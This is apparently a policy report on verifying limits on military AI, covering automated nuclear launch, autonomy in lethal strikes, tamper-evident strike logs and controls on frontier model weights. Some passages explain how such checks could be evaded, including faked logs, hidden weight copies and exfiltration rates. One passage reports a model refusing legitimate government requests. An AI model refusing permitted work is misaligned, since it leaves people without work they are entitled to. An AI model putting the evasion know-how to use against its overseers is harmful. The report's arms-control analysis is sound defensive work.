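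Perimeter might have satisfied the Lima statement, because a person in the bunker still made the final decision. A ban on "AI" might also not have covered it, since the system as described followed fixed rules, and RSIS uses the term only for systems trained on large datasets. A launch ban should therefore cover any kind of automation. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) proposes such an agreement, which would rule out any automatic trigger for nuclear weapons.

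The use of AI in early warning is only slightly easier to observe. Satellites revealed the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they cannot detect new software inside a radar station.

CNAS also suggests banning something easier to observe, nuclear-armed bombers and submarines without crews. A crew can keep physical control of the weapons if software fails or an enemy hacks it. A new bomber takes several years to develop and test, which would give a rival a reasonable chance of learning whether it carries people. In 2021 CNAS knew of no state that had fielded such a craft, although Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. The ban would not affect missiles, which have no crews, or the software that advises the people who launch them.

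### Rules that states might keep without inspection

CNAS argues that the best rules are self-enforcing, meaning that a state hurts itself by breaking them. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

Countries may comply with a ban on automated nuclear launch out of self-interest, because an accidental launch would likely bring retaliation against the country that made the mistake. If sensors produced 100 ambiguous alerts a year and launch software mistook one in 10,000 for an attack, the chance of an accidental launch would be about 1 percent a year, or 26 percent over 30 years. No government could be confident that the error rate was even that low, because there are no real nuclear attacks on which to train or test the software.

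This reasoning holds even if a rival violates the limit. If one state automates its launches, the other gains nothing by doing the same and only adds a second source of accidents. In the deterrence condition, the gain from cheating is negative, so a state has no reason to cheat even if the probability of detection is zero.

Most wartime restraint is less secure than a self-enforcing rule. Lamberth and Scharre recount that Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation in kind. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. A self-enforcing rule should survive such an accident, because each side has reason to keep it whatever the other does.

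CNAS calls the harm from a rival's cheating "relatively minimal", arguing that most states would sign only if they already followed the rule. This understates the danger, since a rival's faulty launcher could destroy a country that had kept its word. The argument supports only the weaker claim that one violation is unlikely to cause another. It also implies that the rule changes little at first, because states are promising to do what they would have done anyway. The benefit comes later, if the promise makes it harder for a new government to change course.

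A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders at the start of a war may want retaliation to be automatic, which was the purpose of Perimeter. CNAS concedes that such a system could make a crisis safer, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

Automation might also make threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to intervene. The researchers randomly assigned them to read about either an automated nuclear launch system or a threat that humans would carry out. All three studies gave some evidence that the automated threat was more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent, and answers to a survey may differ from decisions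 in a crisis.

These two motives affect verification differently. A state that wants to frighten its rivals has to tell them about its automated launcher, so it would break the rule openly, but one that only wants to guarantee retaliation could keep its system secret. Self-interest gives the least protection against secret violations.

### A crisis with twelve minutes of warning

Speed is the usual argument for automation. In a hypothetical crisis, radar indicates that missiles will land in twelve minutes. Officers need four minutes to assess the warning and three to reach the head of state, who then has five minutes to decide. Software that assessed the warning in seconds would leave almost nine minutes for the decision. Automating the launch would save those minutes too, but only by taking the decision away from the head of state.

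Launching sooner helps a state only if its weapons or leaders would not survive an attack. A state with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait for the warheads to land, confirm what happened and then retaliate, so it loses almost nothing by leaving the decision to a person. A state whose missiles are all in known locations has more reason to hurry, and the ban on automated launch is weakest for such a state.

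Shanahan warns that if AI could reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, countries would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate and would be more tempted to strike first. A rule against automated launch could therefore fail because of AI used to find weapons, even if that AI plays no part in launching them.

The early-warning ban does much worse in this crisis because the four minutes AI saves are valuable to the side that uses it. Schwartz and Horowitz note that some scholars expect better warning to stabilise a crisis by giving leaders time to think. Others fear that a model trained on scarce or poisoned data will raise a false alarm and that nobody will dare to overrule it. Since a government can reasonably believe that it would gain from breaking the ban, it would comply only if it feared being caught, and it is very unlikely to be caught.

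### A model that only summarises

A general-purpose model can influence a nuclear decision without choosing anything. Suppose one at a strategic headquarters summarizes radar tracks, satellite detections and intelligence reports in half a page for the commander. The inputs include a technician's note that one of the radars has been faulty since the morning. The model leaves out the note and changes "possible launch" to "launch". With only minutes available, the commander repeats this to the president, who decides.

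The Lima statement allows this because a human made the decision. The 2022 pledge might not, because the summary helped inform the decision, but a government could reply that an officer was involved throughout. Under the proposal from Simmons-Edler and colleagues, it depends on whether a summary counts as advice. An early-warning ban would apply only if the treaty treated the headquarters as part of the warning system. A narrowness limit gives the simplest answer, since it forbids any general-purpose model at a military headquarters.

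AI could also influence nuclear decisions from outside the command system. An intelligence analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports about a rival's mobilisation, and colleagues might edit the summary before it reaches the commander. Shanahan considers this influence arguably a more immediate danger than AI inside the command system, because the people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI shaped what they read. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help a president judge the advice, but a foreign government could not check whether officials had complied.

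The most workable boundary for a ban is probably the warning chain, from the sensors to the person who briefs the head of state, because a government can at least list the systems in it. Starting the ban at the launch order would miss nearly all of a model's influence, and extending it to the source of every input would cover most of a country's intelligence work.

### AI that gives orders to soldiers

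Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want to ban "AI generals", systems that issue battlefield commands to human soldiers. They argue that language models state false things confidently, that people trust fluent advice too much, and that nobody may be accountable for the result when a soldier obeys a machine. They see little demonstrated benefit to offset these risks.

Violations of this rule are easier to detect than violations of the nuclear rules, because many soldiers would receive the orders. Prisoners and defectors could describe them, and a captured handset might contain them. But an army could avoid the ban by having an officer read out what the model wrote. An officer who accepts every course of action that Maven's language models suggest has handed them much of the command without breaking a rule about who issues orders.

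Self-interest may not protect the rule for long either. Officers have good reasons to keep command in human hands, but an army that was losing to a faster opponent would have a strong reason to hand command to AI. In the First World War, Germany at first tried to obey the law that submarines must surface and give warning before sinking merchant ships. But surfacing exposed the submarines to attack by even lightly armed ships, and Germany stopped obeying the law.

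### Named regions and targets

States have kept some weapons out of whole regions. Lamberth and Scharre list successful bans on nuclear weapons on the seabed and in space, and on military bases in Antarctica and on the moon. These bans covered weapons and bases that armed forces did not yet depend on. A base can also be identified by its appearance, whereas a self-steering drone can look exactly like a remotely piloted one.

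CNAS suggests closing demilitarised zones, airliner routes and some disputed waters to autonomous systems. It expects resistance in the most dangerous places, because a government may think that withdrawing its machines weakens its territorial claim. Armed forces could mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals, but a rival would believe the markings only if there was little to gain from faking them. Banning all uncrewed craft from the zone would be a better proxy for autonomy, though it would also prevent some harmless surveillance. The parties would also need a procedure for craft that stray into the zone, since a navigation error could look like a violation.

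Rules can also govern what machines do in a region. CNAS's example is a promise that autonomous craft will never fire first. Other states could often see whether a craft had fired first, even though they could not read its code.

Attacks that break rules about targets also leave evidence, but it rarely shows what software chose the target. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals on AI and nuclear command that two participants in a long-running US-China dialogue published in September 2026. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems or on strategically important infrastructure. Neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

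A country that found an intruder in its command network could not easily tell whether a person had ordered the attack or a program had exceeded its instructions. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. But Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the spy-balloon incident of February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that officials in Beijing can take days to agree on a reply. A ban on all attacks against nuclear command systems, whether by people or machines, would remove the need to tell which was responsible. States may refuse such a ban because those systems would be tempting targets in a major war.

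### The five criteria applied

| | Nuclear launch | Early warning | Orders to soldiers | Regions and targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Very small share of military AI, but the worst possible harm | Some causes of nuclear war by mistake | Direct commands, but not advice | Depends on the list |
| **Observability** | Very poor | Very poor | Fair, unless officers relay the orders | Good for presence or damage, poor for software |
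| **Secrets exposed** | Extreme if inspectors had access | Extreme if inspectors had access | Command methods | Few |
| **Drift** | Slow | Moderate, as AI spreads through intelligence work | Fast, as advice becomes routine | Slow |
| **Breakout time** | Probably months to build and test a launcher, moments to switch it on | Short, if the software is ready | Minutes | Minutes to days |

The main advantage of limits on use over a compute cap is that they go out of date more slowly. A ban on automated launch means the same thing however capable models become, and it needs no yearly revision. Perry World House adds that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so governments have years rather than months before the uses they are regulating become established.

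The ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions is worth adopting without verification, because most nuclear states have their own reasons to comply and a secret violation would give rivals little reason to do the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to early warning or battlefield command, where a state might gain from cheating. Outsiders could check a regional ban only if it covered every uncrewed craft.

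The greatest weakness of all four deployment-context limits is their incomplete coverage. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command used a general-purpose model for targeting, which a narrowness limit would have forbidden. Because the weapons were conventional and humans gave the orders, the deployment-context limits would have allowed it unless the parties had put Iran or those kinds of target on the list.

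## Limits on autonomy in lethal decisions

A limit on autonomy restricts what a weapon may do without a person's decision, regardless of which model it runs or where an army uses it. Diplomats usually define an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) uses the same wording. Selecting a target means deciding which vehicle or person to attack, engaging it means carrying out the attack, and "further" is included because a person always switches the weapon on.

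### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

People can control such a weapon to different degrees. Under the strictest rule, a drone that hunts tanks, for example, sends a picture of each tank to an operator, who has to approve each attack. Specialists call this a human "in the loop". Under a looser rule, the drone announces its target and attacks ten seconds later unless the operator stops it, which puts the human "on the loop". A commander can also leave the drone alone after setting limits before launch, for instance that it may attack only tanks, inside a square five kilometres across, for thirty minutes.

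Approval and veto have opposite results when the operator is overloaded. Suppose a swarm proposes six targets a minute and its operator can properly examine four. If the operator must approve each strike, the swarm doesn't attack the other two, but if the operator can only veto, it attacks them without anyone having examined them.

How well limits set before launch work depends on how accurately the commander predicts what the drone will encounter. Restricting the drone to thirty minutes of operation and one type of target may prevent most mistakes in an empty desert, but in a town, civilians could enter the target area five minutes after launch with no one monitoring it.

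Even human approval of each strike can mean very little. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) examined a Pentagon directive that relied on a human operator to "select" targets. The directive did not specify whether the operator had to pick out a target on the screen or could just say "Go" when the machine offered one. Gubrud and Altmann wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped to found the campaign for a ban. They propose a demanding standard, under which the commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and must hold fire if the available information is too poor for that.

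Current American targeting would struggle to meet this standard. The roughly 1,000 targets reported for the first day of the war with Iran average one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, so they may have spent much longer on each target, but they started from a machine's assessment. This process would satisfy a treaty that required only human approval.

### What an autonomy limit forbids

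Limits on autonomy and narrowness limits forbid different systems, because how autonomous a system is doesn't depend on how narrow it is. For example, a program that only labels vehicles becomes part of a fully autonomous weapon once engineers add a rule such as "attack anything labelled a tank with more than 95 percent confidence", but the program is still as narrow as before.

| | Attacks without human approval | Only advises people |
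|---|---|---|
| **Narrow system** | Tank-hunting drone: an autonomy limit forbids it, a narrowness limit allows it | Classifier on an analyst's screen: both allow it |
| **General-purpose model** | AI agent that picks targets and launches drones: both forbid it | Language model that ranks targets for an officer: an autonomy limit allows it, a narrowness limit forbids it |

Most proposals make an exception for weapons such as the American Phalanx gun, which can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a person would react too slowly. Gubrud and Altmann would allow this only to defend places or vehicles with people in them, under human supervision and never against human targets. If there is time for a person to decide, the system has to wait for that decision. Much of this exception depends on things inspectors can see, such as where the gun stands, so it should cause fewer disputes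 than an exception based on a weapon's stated purpose.

### What governments agreed in 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It has 128 member states and separate protocols for particular weapons, including blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. They have held expert discussions on autonomous weapons since 2014 and adopted non-binding guidelines in 2019.

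At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this group, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed it. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

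*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text shrank during the last night. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

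The conference therefore gave its experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including Israel, the United States and Russia. At the conference, it recorded 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

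Verification has played surprisingly little part in this dispute. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) contrasts the dispute with earlier arms-control debates, in which opponents sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext. One exception is the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but recommended research into ways to verify it.

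Talks outside the United Nations have not produced a binding rule either. The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries there, 35 endorsed non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not.

China and the US have dealt with military AI mainly at their leaders' meetings. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Donald Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

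Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's report of the interview, he said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These promises are very different, because a president who orders an invasion satisfies the second even if every drone then picks its own targets.

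The Chinese account leaves unclear which promise Xi made. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Bessent's remarks included no way of checking compliance, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. For now, the understanding is best read as a statement of intent, broader but less precise than the 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions.

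If an autonomous weapon attacked by mistake, its owner could still use the incident channel to quickly tell the other side that the attack was unintended. But the other side would have no reason to believe this unless the owner could show records that the other side trusted.

### Keeping AI away from the firing circuit

A drone's navigation, sensors, communications and weapon release can be separate subsystems, each with its own software. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses this separation to reduce what inspectors have to see.

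1. The two states agree which subsystem releases the weapon, and the owner opens that subsystem to inspectors.
2. The owner can keep everything else closed, including the operating system. Inspectors assume that AI controls all the closed parts.
3. Inspectors trace every connection into the firing subsystem. If an order to fire could come from a closed part, they cannot certify the weapon.
4. If an order can come only from a source that they have examined and that a person controls, the weapon passes.

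The simplest design that passes has no wire between the closed computers and the release mechanism. A more flexible design uses a checkpoint, a small program that lets some messages into the firing subsystem and stops others. The checkpoint might let a navigation AI send a target's coordinates but not an order to fire. Since every order has to go through this one program, engineers can keep it short enough for an inspector to understand.

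This inspection reveals much less than an inspection for narrowness, because inspectors don't see inside the targeting model. They do learn how the weapon fires and what the checkpoint accepts as a valid order. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that this openness makes a system easier to hack, and an enemy who knows what a valid order looks like can more easily forge or block one.

The main weakness is that the drone could send its video to a computer at its base, which could pick a target and send back a valid order to fire. Nothing aboard the drone would have broken the rule, and an inspection of the drone would show only that the order came from outside. Mittelsteadt's method requires inspectors to trace orders to a human, so they would also have to examine the control station and every computer that could send orders through it. They would need much more access than for the firing subsystem alone,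 and they still could not detect an operator who fires whenever prompted.

A checkpoint that accepts coordinates from AI leaves another gap. An operator could approve an attack on one lorry while the navigation system sends the coordinates of a different one, in which case the machine has chosen the target. To close this gap, the checkpoint would have to tie each order to the target the operator saw.

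Some weapons have no separate trigger to isolate. A one-way attack drone destroys its target by flying into it, so the software that steers it also determines what it hits. The method therefore suits aircraft that release bombs or missiles much better than the cheap drones an army can send in large numbers. Even for larger aircraft, Mittelsteadt expects many current designs to be too interconnected to divide easily, and armed forces to have to phase in the change as they replace old systems.

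Inspectors could check more quickly by looking for AI chips in the firing subsystem. This would expose little of the design, but it could miss a small model running on an ordinary processor, which may be fast enough on a light drone. Finding an AI chip elsewhere on the drone would not show whether the drone uses AI to fire, since the chip may only help with navigation.

A software update can make all these inspections out of date within minutes. Mittelsteadt proposes three ways to detect changes made after an inspection.

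| Method | How it works | What it reveals | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code fingerprint | Inspectors store a fingerprint of the approved software, then compute it again on later visits | Almost nothing about the software | A dishonest device could report the old fingerprint, and a harmless update also changes it |
| Scrambled software | Inspectors keep a copy that runs normally but that people cannot easily read, and compare it with later copies | Some of what the software can do, and possibly its weaknesses | In 2021, experts could undo the best scrambling in about a day |
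| Radiation sensor | A sensor learns the electromagnetic signals that the computer gives off when it runs approved software, and reports unfamiliar ones | Little, because the signals are garbled | Ageing chips, power lines and jammers also change the signals |

In DARPA-funded research, a technique nearly identical to the radiation sensor's detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But inspectors also need to know the false alarm rate, which could rise in combat, where drones fly among radars and jammers. If the sensor raised a false alarm on one drone in a thousand each day, a fleet of 10,000 would produce ten a day. Mittelsteadt also suggests a device that regularly broadcasts the weapon's fingerprint to inspectors. Armed forces would probably switch it off in wartime, because a transmitter can reveal a weapon's position.

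### Logs that a state discloses later

Gubrud and Altmann propose that states should be able to prove, after an attack, that a person ordered it. They gave up on proving in advance that a weapon cannot act alone. Altmann's 2024 article updates their five-step scheme.

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the orders, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired.
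2. When the operator orders an attack, a device at the station computes a fingerprint of the recording and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box", because its design is public.
3. The station sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the weapon. Its arrival shows that the weapon and the station were in contact.
4. An international organisation regularly collects the fingerprints from both boxes. The recordings stay with the state that made them.
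5. Months later, the organisation asks for the recordings of certain attacks, which it picks at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes their fingerprints again to see whether anyone has altered a recording, and checks that the order came before the shot.

Random checks could be quite effective if the recordings were genuine. If 2 percent of recorded attacks had no human order behind them, examining 100 attacks at random would give the organisation an 87 percent chance of finding at least one such attack.

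The scheme reveals little during the war. Nobody can reconstruct a recording from its fingerprint, so Gubrud and Altmann think a thief who stole the whole database would learn nothing useful. This is a little optimistic, because the fingerprints include times, which show how often an army attacks and when it is busiest. The recordings reveal more, including how good the sensors are and how operators work. Altmann would let states withhold the recordings until this information no longer mattered to the fighting, though probably not for much longer than a year, and a camera's limitations may need to stay secret for longer.

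A matching fingerprint proves that nobody changed the recording after it was made, but not that the recording was genuine. A state could feed the recorder a generated video of an operator at work, so inspectors would have to check the cameras and cables as well as the glass box. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave an order.

A state could also use a weapon without a glass box, and the organisation would then have to learn of the attack from someone else. If a victim reports a drone strike at five past two, and no station has a fingerprint from around that time, the accused state would have to explain why the fingerprint is missing. But the victim might have mistaken an artillery shell for a drone, or one country's drone for another's.

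A permitted attack can also look like a violation. If the enemy jams the link a second after an operator approves a strike, the fingerprint never reaches the weapon, and its glass box contains a shot without matching proof of contact. One-way drones would have to send their data back before impact, because the record would be destroyed with the drone. Jamming could block that transmission as well.

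The most basic limitation is that a recording of an operator approving a strike doesn't show whether the operator thought about the target. Investigators could learn something from how long the operator looked and what was on the screen. They could expose an operator who approved forty strikes in a minute, but probably not one who spent ten seconds on each and always accepted the machine's recommendation.

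The equipment is cheap compared with the weapons, and armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. Altmann sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle, and judges that the scheme could check compliance with "an adequate degree of certainty". That seems premature, since Altmann also says that ways of cheating still need systematic study. The scheme needs trials in which one team runs the drones and another tries to fake the logs.

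### Whether autonomy is easier to verify than narrowness

Before a war, a limit on autonomy is no easier to verify than a narrowness limit. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, sensors, weapons and computer. Gubrud and Altmann warn that converting one into the other could be as simple as flipping a software switch if the drone can already find, track and rank targets and needs only permission to attack. To break a narrowness limit, an army would at least have to obtain a general-purpose model and connect it to its military systems.

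A ban on all armed drones would avoid this problem, like the ban on small ones that Lamberth and Scharre suggest. Altmann considers a full ban the best solution for security but thinks it comes too late. By 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones, and they will not give them up soon.

Once fighting starts, the weapons' behaviour provides some evidence of autonomy. Altmann names two signs: drones react to a target faster than a person could, or a swarm splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly direct. If thirty groups attack different targets at the same moment and the control station has room for only four people, there is reason to ask whether people directed every attack.

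Jamming is a third source of evidence. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that an autonomous weapon can, in theory, keep working after it loses contact with its operator. If a drone loses its link and then attacks a vehicle that arrived afterwards, software aboard the drone must have chosen the target. Most cases would be less clear, because the operator may have approved the vehicle before the link failed, leaving the drone only to follow it, or may have been steering through a fibre-optic cable all along.

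A cheat can disguise some of these signs, but loses some military advantage by doing so. Altmann thinks speed is probably the strongest military reason for autonomy. An army that programs its drones to wait several seconds before each attack, so that they seem to have a human operator, loses much of that speed. In terms of the deterrence condition, hiding reduces the gain from cheating but does not remove it, because the slower drones would still need fewer operators and could still attack through jamming.

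Battlefield evidence has not been conclusive so far. Foreign governments, journalists and researchers had wreckage and video from the wars in Libya and Ukraine, yet in 2024 Altmann, a specialist who wanted a ban, could write only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya in 2020 and in Ukraine in 2023. Such evidence also comes late, after the weapon has been useful and when the two sides may already be at war with each other.

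Gubrud and Altmann expect preparations to reveal a violation earlier, because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide on a large scale. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that intelligence, routine inspections and checks after attacks should together deter any member from cheating. Their argument is more plausible for a new type of weapon than for a software change to an existing one. Engineers can do much of the training for a software change in simulation, and a flight test with a supervisor watching looks much like a permitted exercise.

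Autonomy limits have one advantage over narrowness limits, which is that they apply to attacks. An attack happens at a definite place and time, does visible damage and has a victim who wants it investigated. An officer who breaks a narrowness limit by using a forbidden chatbot to plan a supply route leaves no such evidence. A state can also answer questions about an attack without disclosing its targeting model. Autonomy limits are therefore easier to verify for past attacks, provided that states keep honest logs, but not for what a weapon could do in the future, which is what a government most wants to know before a war.

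### A treaty among willing states

After the defeat in Geneva, which came without a vote, Løvold concluded that states serious about limiting these weapons would have to seek limits elsewhere. They could write a separate treaty, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. It would not need the consent of the United States or Russia, and its supporters think it could change behaviour even without inspections.

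Gubrud and Altmann argue that states regularly obey some rules of war that nobody verifies. They cite the bans on bullets that expand in the body and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Some such rules have become customary law, which binds even states that never signed a treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would start with the clear principle that a person must decide on each use of violent force. Member states would make violations a crime under their own laws and require soldiers to refuse to take part and to report what they knew. Independent groups could collect evidence, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor does for those weapons. Gubrud and Altmann hope this would establish the norm and allow time to work out detailed limits.

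The obvious objection is that the countries with the most capable armed forces would not join such a treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five members that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving. Bullets and fragments are also weak comparisons, because an army gives up little by avoiding them, while an army without autonomous weapons might lose to one that has them.

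A treaty among willing states could still have some influence on states that don't join. Gubrud and Altmann's version forbids members to transfer autonomous weapons or broker their sale, which would shrink the market. If Belgium, a NATO member that helped lead the campaign for a protocol in Geneva, joined a treaty, it might have to ask how its allies' drones choose their targets.

Members could also do the practical work that verification lacks by fitting glass boxes to their own drones, finding out how people cheat, and improving the design before any major power had to rely on it. Altmann suggests that states could begin voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the fingerprints. A government could then use its logs to defend itself against a false accusation, which gives even a state outside the treaty a reason to keep them.

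Still, the treaty is not a substitute for an agreement between rivals. If the United States and China both stay out of it, it does nothing to reassure either about the other.

### The five criteria applied

| | Approval of each strike | Supervision with a veto | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Attacks on targets that machines choose, but not planning or targeting advice | Lower, because attacks that nobody examines go ahead | Lowest, because the weapon is free to choose within its limits |
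| **Observability** | Very poor before an attack, fair afterwards with honest logs | Poor, because a supervisor who does nothing looks like one who agrees | Fair for an attack outside the agreed area or on a forbidden target |
| **Secrets exposed** | Design of the firing subsystem, and old recordings | The same | Commanders' plans, unless they disclose the limits later |
| **Drift** | Fast, as approval becomes routine | Fast, as the number of machines per supervisor grows | Moderate, as drones fly further and for longer |
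| **Breakout time** | Seconds for a software change, perhaps weeks to rewire a fleet | None, because the weapon can already attack alone | Seconds to widen the limits |

The strictest version, approval of each strike, is the best of the three, and isolating the firing circuit would lengthen its breakout time. Mittelsteadt quotes the American negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to reveal any militarily significant violation in time for an effective response. A rule fails that test if an army can break it by changing a setting, but it might pass if the army would have to rewire thousands of aircraft.

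Requiring officers to approve each strike would restrict swarm controllers, which every definition of narrowness allows. But armies could still use general-purpose models to plan operations and to choose the targets that officers approve. Narrowness limits and strike approval therefore address mostly different harms, and a government worried about both would gain little by exchanging one for the other. Only Gubrud and Altmann's standard, which forbids commanders to rely on a machine's assessment, would also restrict targeting advice, but no one could tell from a log what a commander had relied on.

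The rule that a person approves each strike is more vulnerable to drift than its fixed wording suggests. If a headquarters receives ten times as many proposed targets with the same staff, officers will have a tenth of the time to review each one. To limit this, a treaty could cap the number of attacks that one control station may approve in an hour. Inspectors could count these from the timestamps in the glass boxes without opening any recordings. An army could get round the cap by building more stations, but it would have to staff them.

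## Limits on access to frontier model weights

Nobody can run a model without its weights, so an agreement could also limit who may hold or use the weights of frontier models. Such a limit would not require defining "narrow" or deciding how much human approval is enough. Its three main versions have quite different effects.

A custody ban would stop armed forces from receiving frontier weights. It would also have to stop them from using frontier models over a network, because otherwise they could send their questions to a company's servers and lose very little.

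A hosted-access rule would let armed forces use frontier models only by sending requests to a monitored data centre. They could not install the models on drones or on their own closed networks.

A transfer ban would stop states and their companies from giving frontier weights to other states, but it would not limit how a state's own military uses them.

| Rule | Who holds the weights | Records | What an outside state could confirm |
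|---|---|---|---|
| Custody ban | Civilian developers | Developers' lists of copies, and the models loaded in military data centres | That declared military computers run only approved models, but not that the army has no copy |
| Hosted access | The host, which could be a company or a neutral body | Requests, answers, users and any movement of the weights | That the declared site runs the approved model, if inspectors can monitor it |
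| Transfer ban | Each state's own developers and government | Export licences and the recipients of permitted transfers | That nobody has published the weights, but little about private transfers |

### Why copies are hard to control

Inspectors who watch a state delete a file of model weights learn only that one copy is gone. The state may have kept others, so deleting the file doesn't guarantee a reduction in the way that destroying a missile does.

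The files are also easy to hide. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 1.5 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The drive needs no power in storage, and no satellite could find it.

Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a company that checks its files after a theft will find nothing missing. Nuclear inspectors can compare the material a plant should have produced with the material it has, and treat a shortfall as a warning. This method doesn't work for weights, because making a copy uses up nothing. A state can compute a file's fingerprint to prove that it has a copy, but it has no way to show that it doesn't have one. If it declared fifty copies and deleted them all on camera, inspectors still wouldn't know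 whether a fifty-first existed.

Inspectors of military data centres would need a list of approved models rather than forbidden ones, because changing a single weight in a forbidden model would give it a new fingerprint that no longer matched the list.

A hidden copy is useless until someone loads it onto suitable hardware. Holding a 1.5-terabyte model in memory takes at least 19 H100 chips, slightly more than the 16 that the draft treaty on superintelligence would allow outside monitored sites. A state that tracks its rival's chips therefore has some idea of where a stolen or undeclared model could run. But newer chips have more memory, smaller models need fewer chips, and even 19 chips are easy to conceal.

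### Keeping the weights in one place

To monitor how people use a model, inspectors have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and close monitoring of the data centre itself. Inspectors would then watch one site rather than search a whole country for copies.

A slow outgoing connection could make weights harder to steal, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A user who receives 100 tokens a second needs about 400 bytes a second, so 40 kilobytes a second would be enough for a headquarters with 100 people using the model at once. A 1.5-terabyte file disguised as answers would take about 14 months to leave over that connection. Over a connection for 10,000 simultaneous users, it would take just over four days. Slow connections could therefore protect a model that serves one headquarters,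 but not one that serves an entire army. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying drives out of the building.

Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one in service. Scher and Thiergart propose running the model, both during testing and in everyday use, in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. The chip can then show that the code and weights are the same in both cases. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

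A host could also offer a model that refuses requests that would violate the agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the models of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for later ones. Refusals can block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Refusals only restrain users who can't alter the weights, so this approach depends on secure hosting.

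Hosting has a serious gap because inspectors can vouch only for the period after monitoring begins. If an army copied a model the week before, inspectors would not detect the copy, even if security at the data centre were perfect. The rule would work best for models trained inside a monitored site from the start, and worst for the models that armed forces already use.

### Proving that a shared model has not spread

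Permitted transfers raise a similar problem. If the United States gave an ally the weights of a frontier model for planning supply routes, the ally could retrain the model to choose targets, or pass a copy to a third country. To reassure the United States, the ally would have to show that it had done neither.

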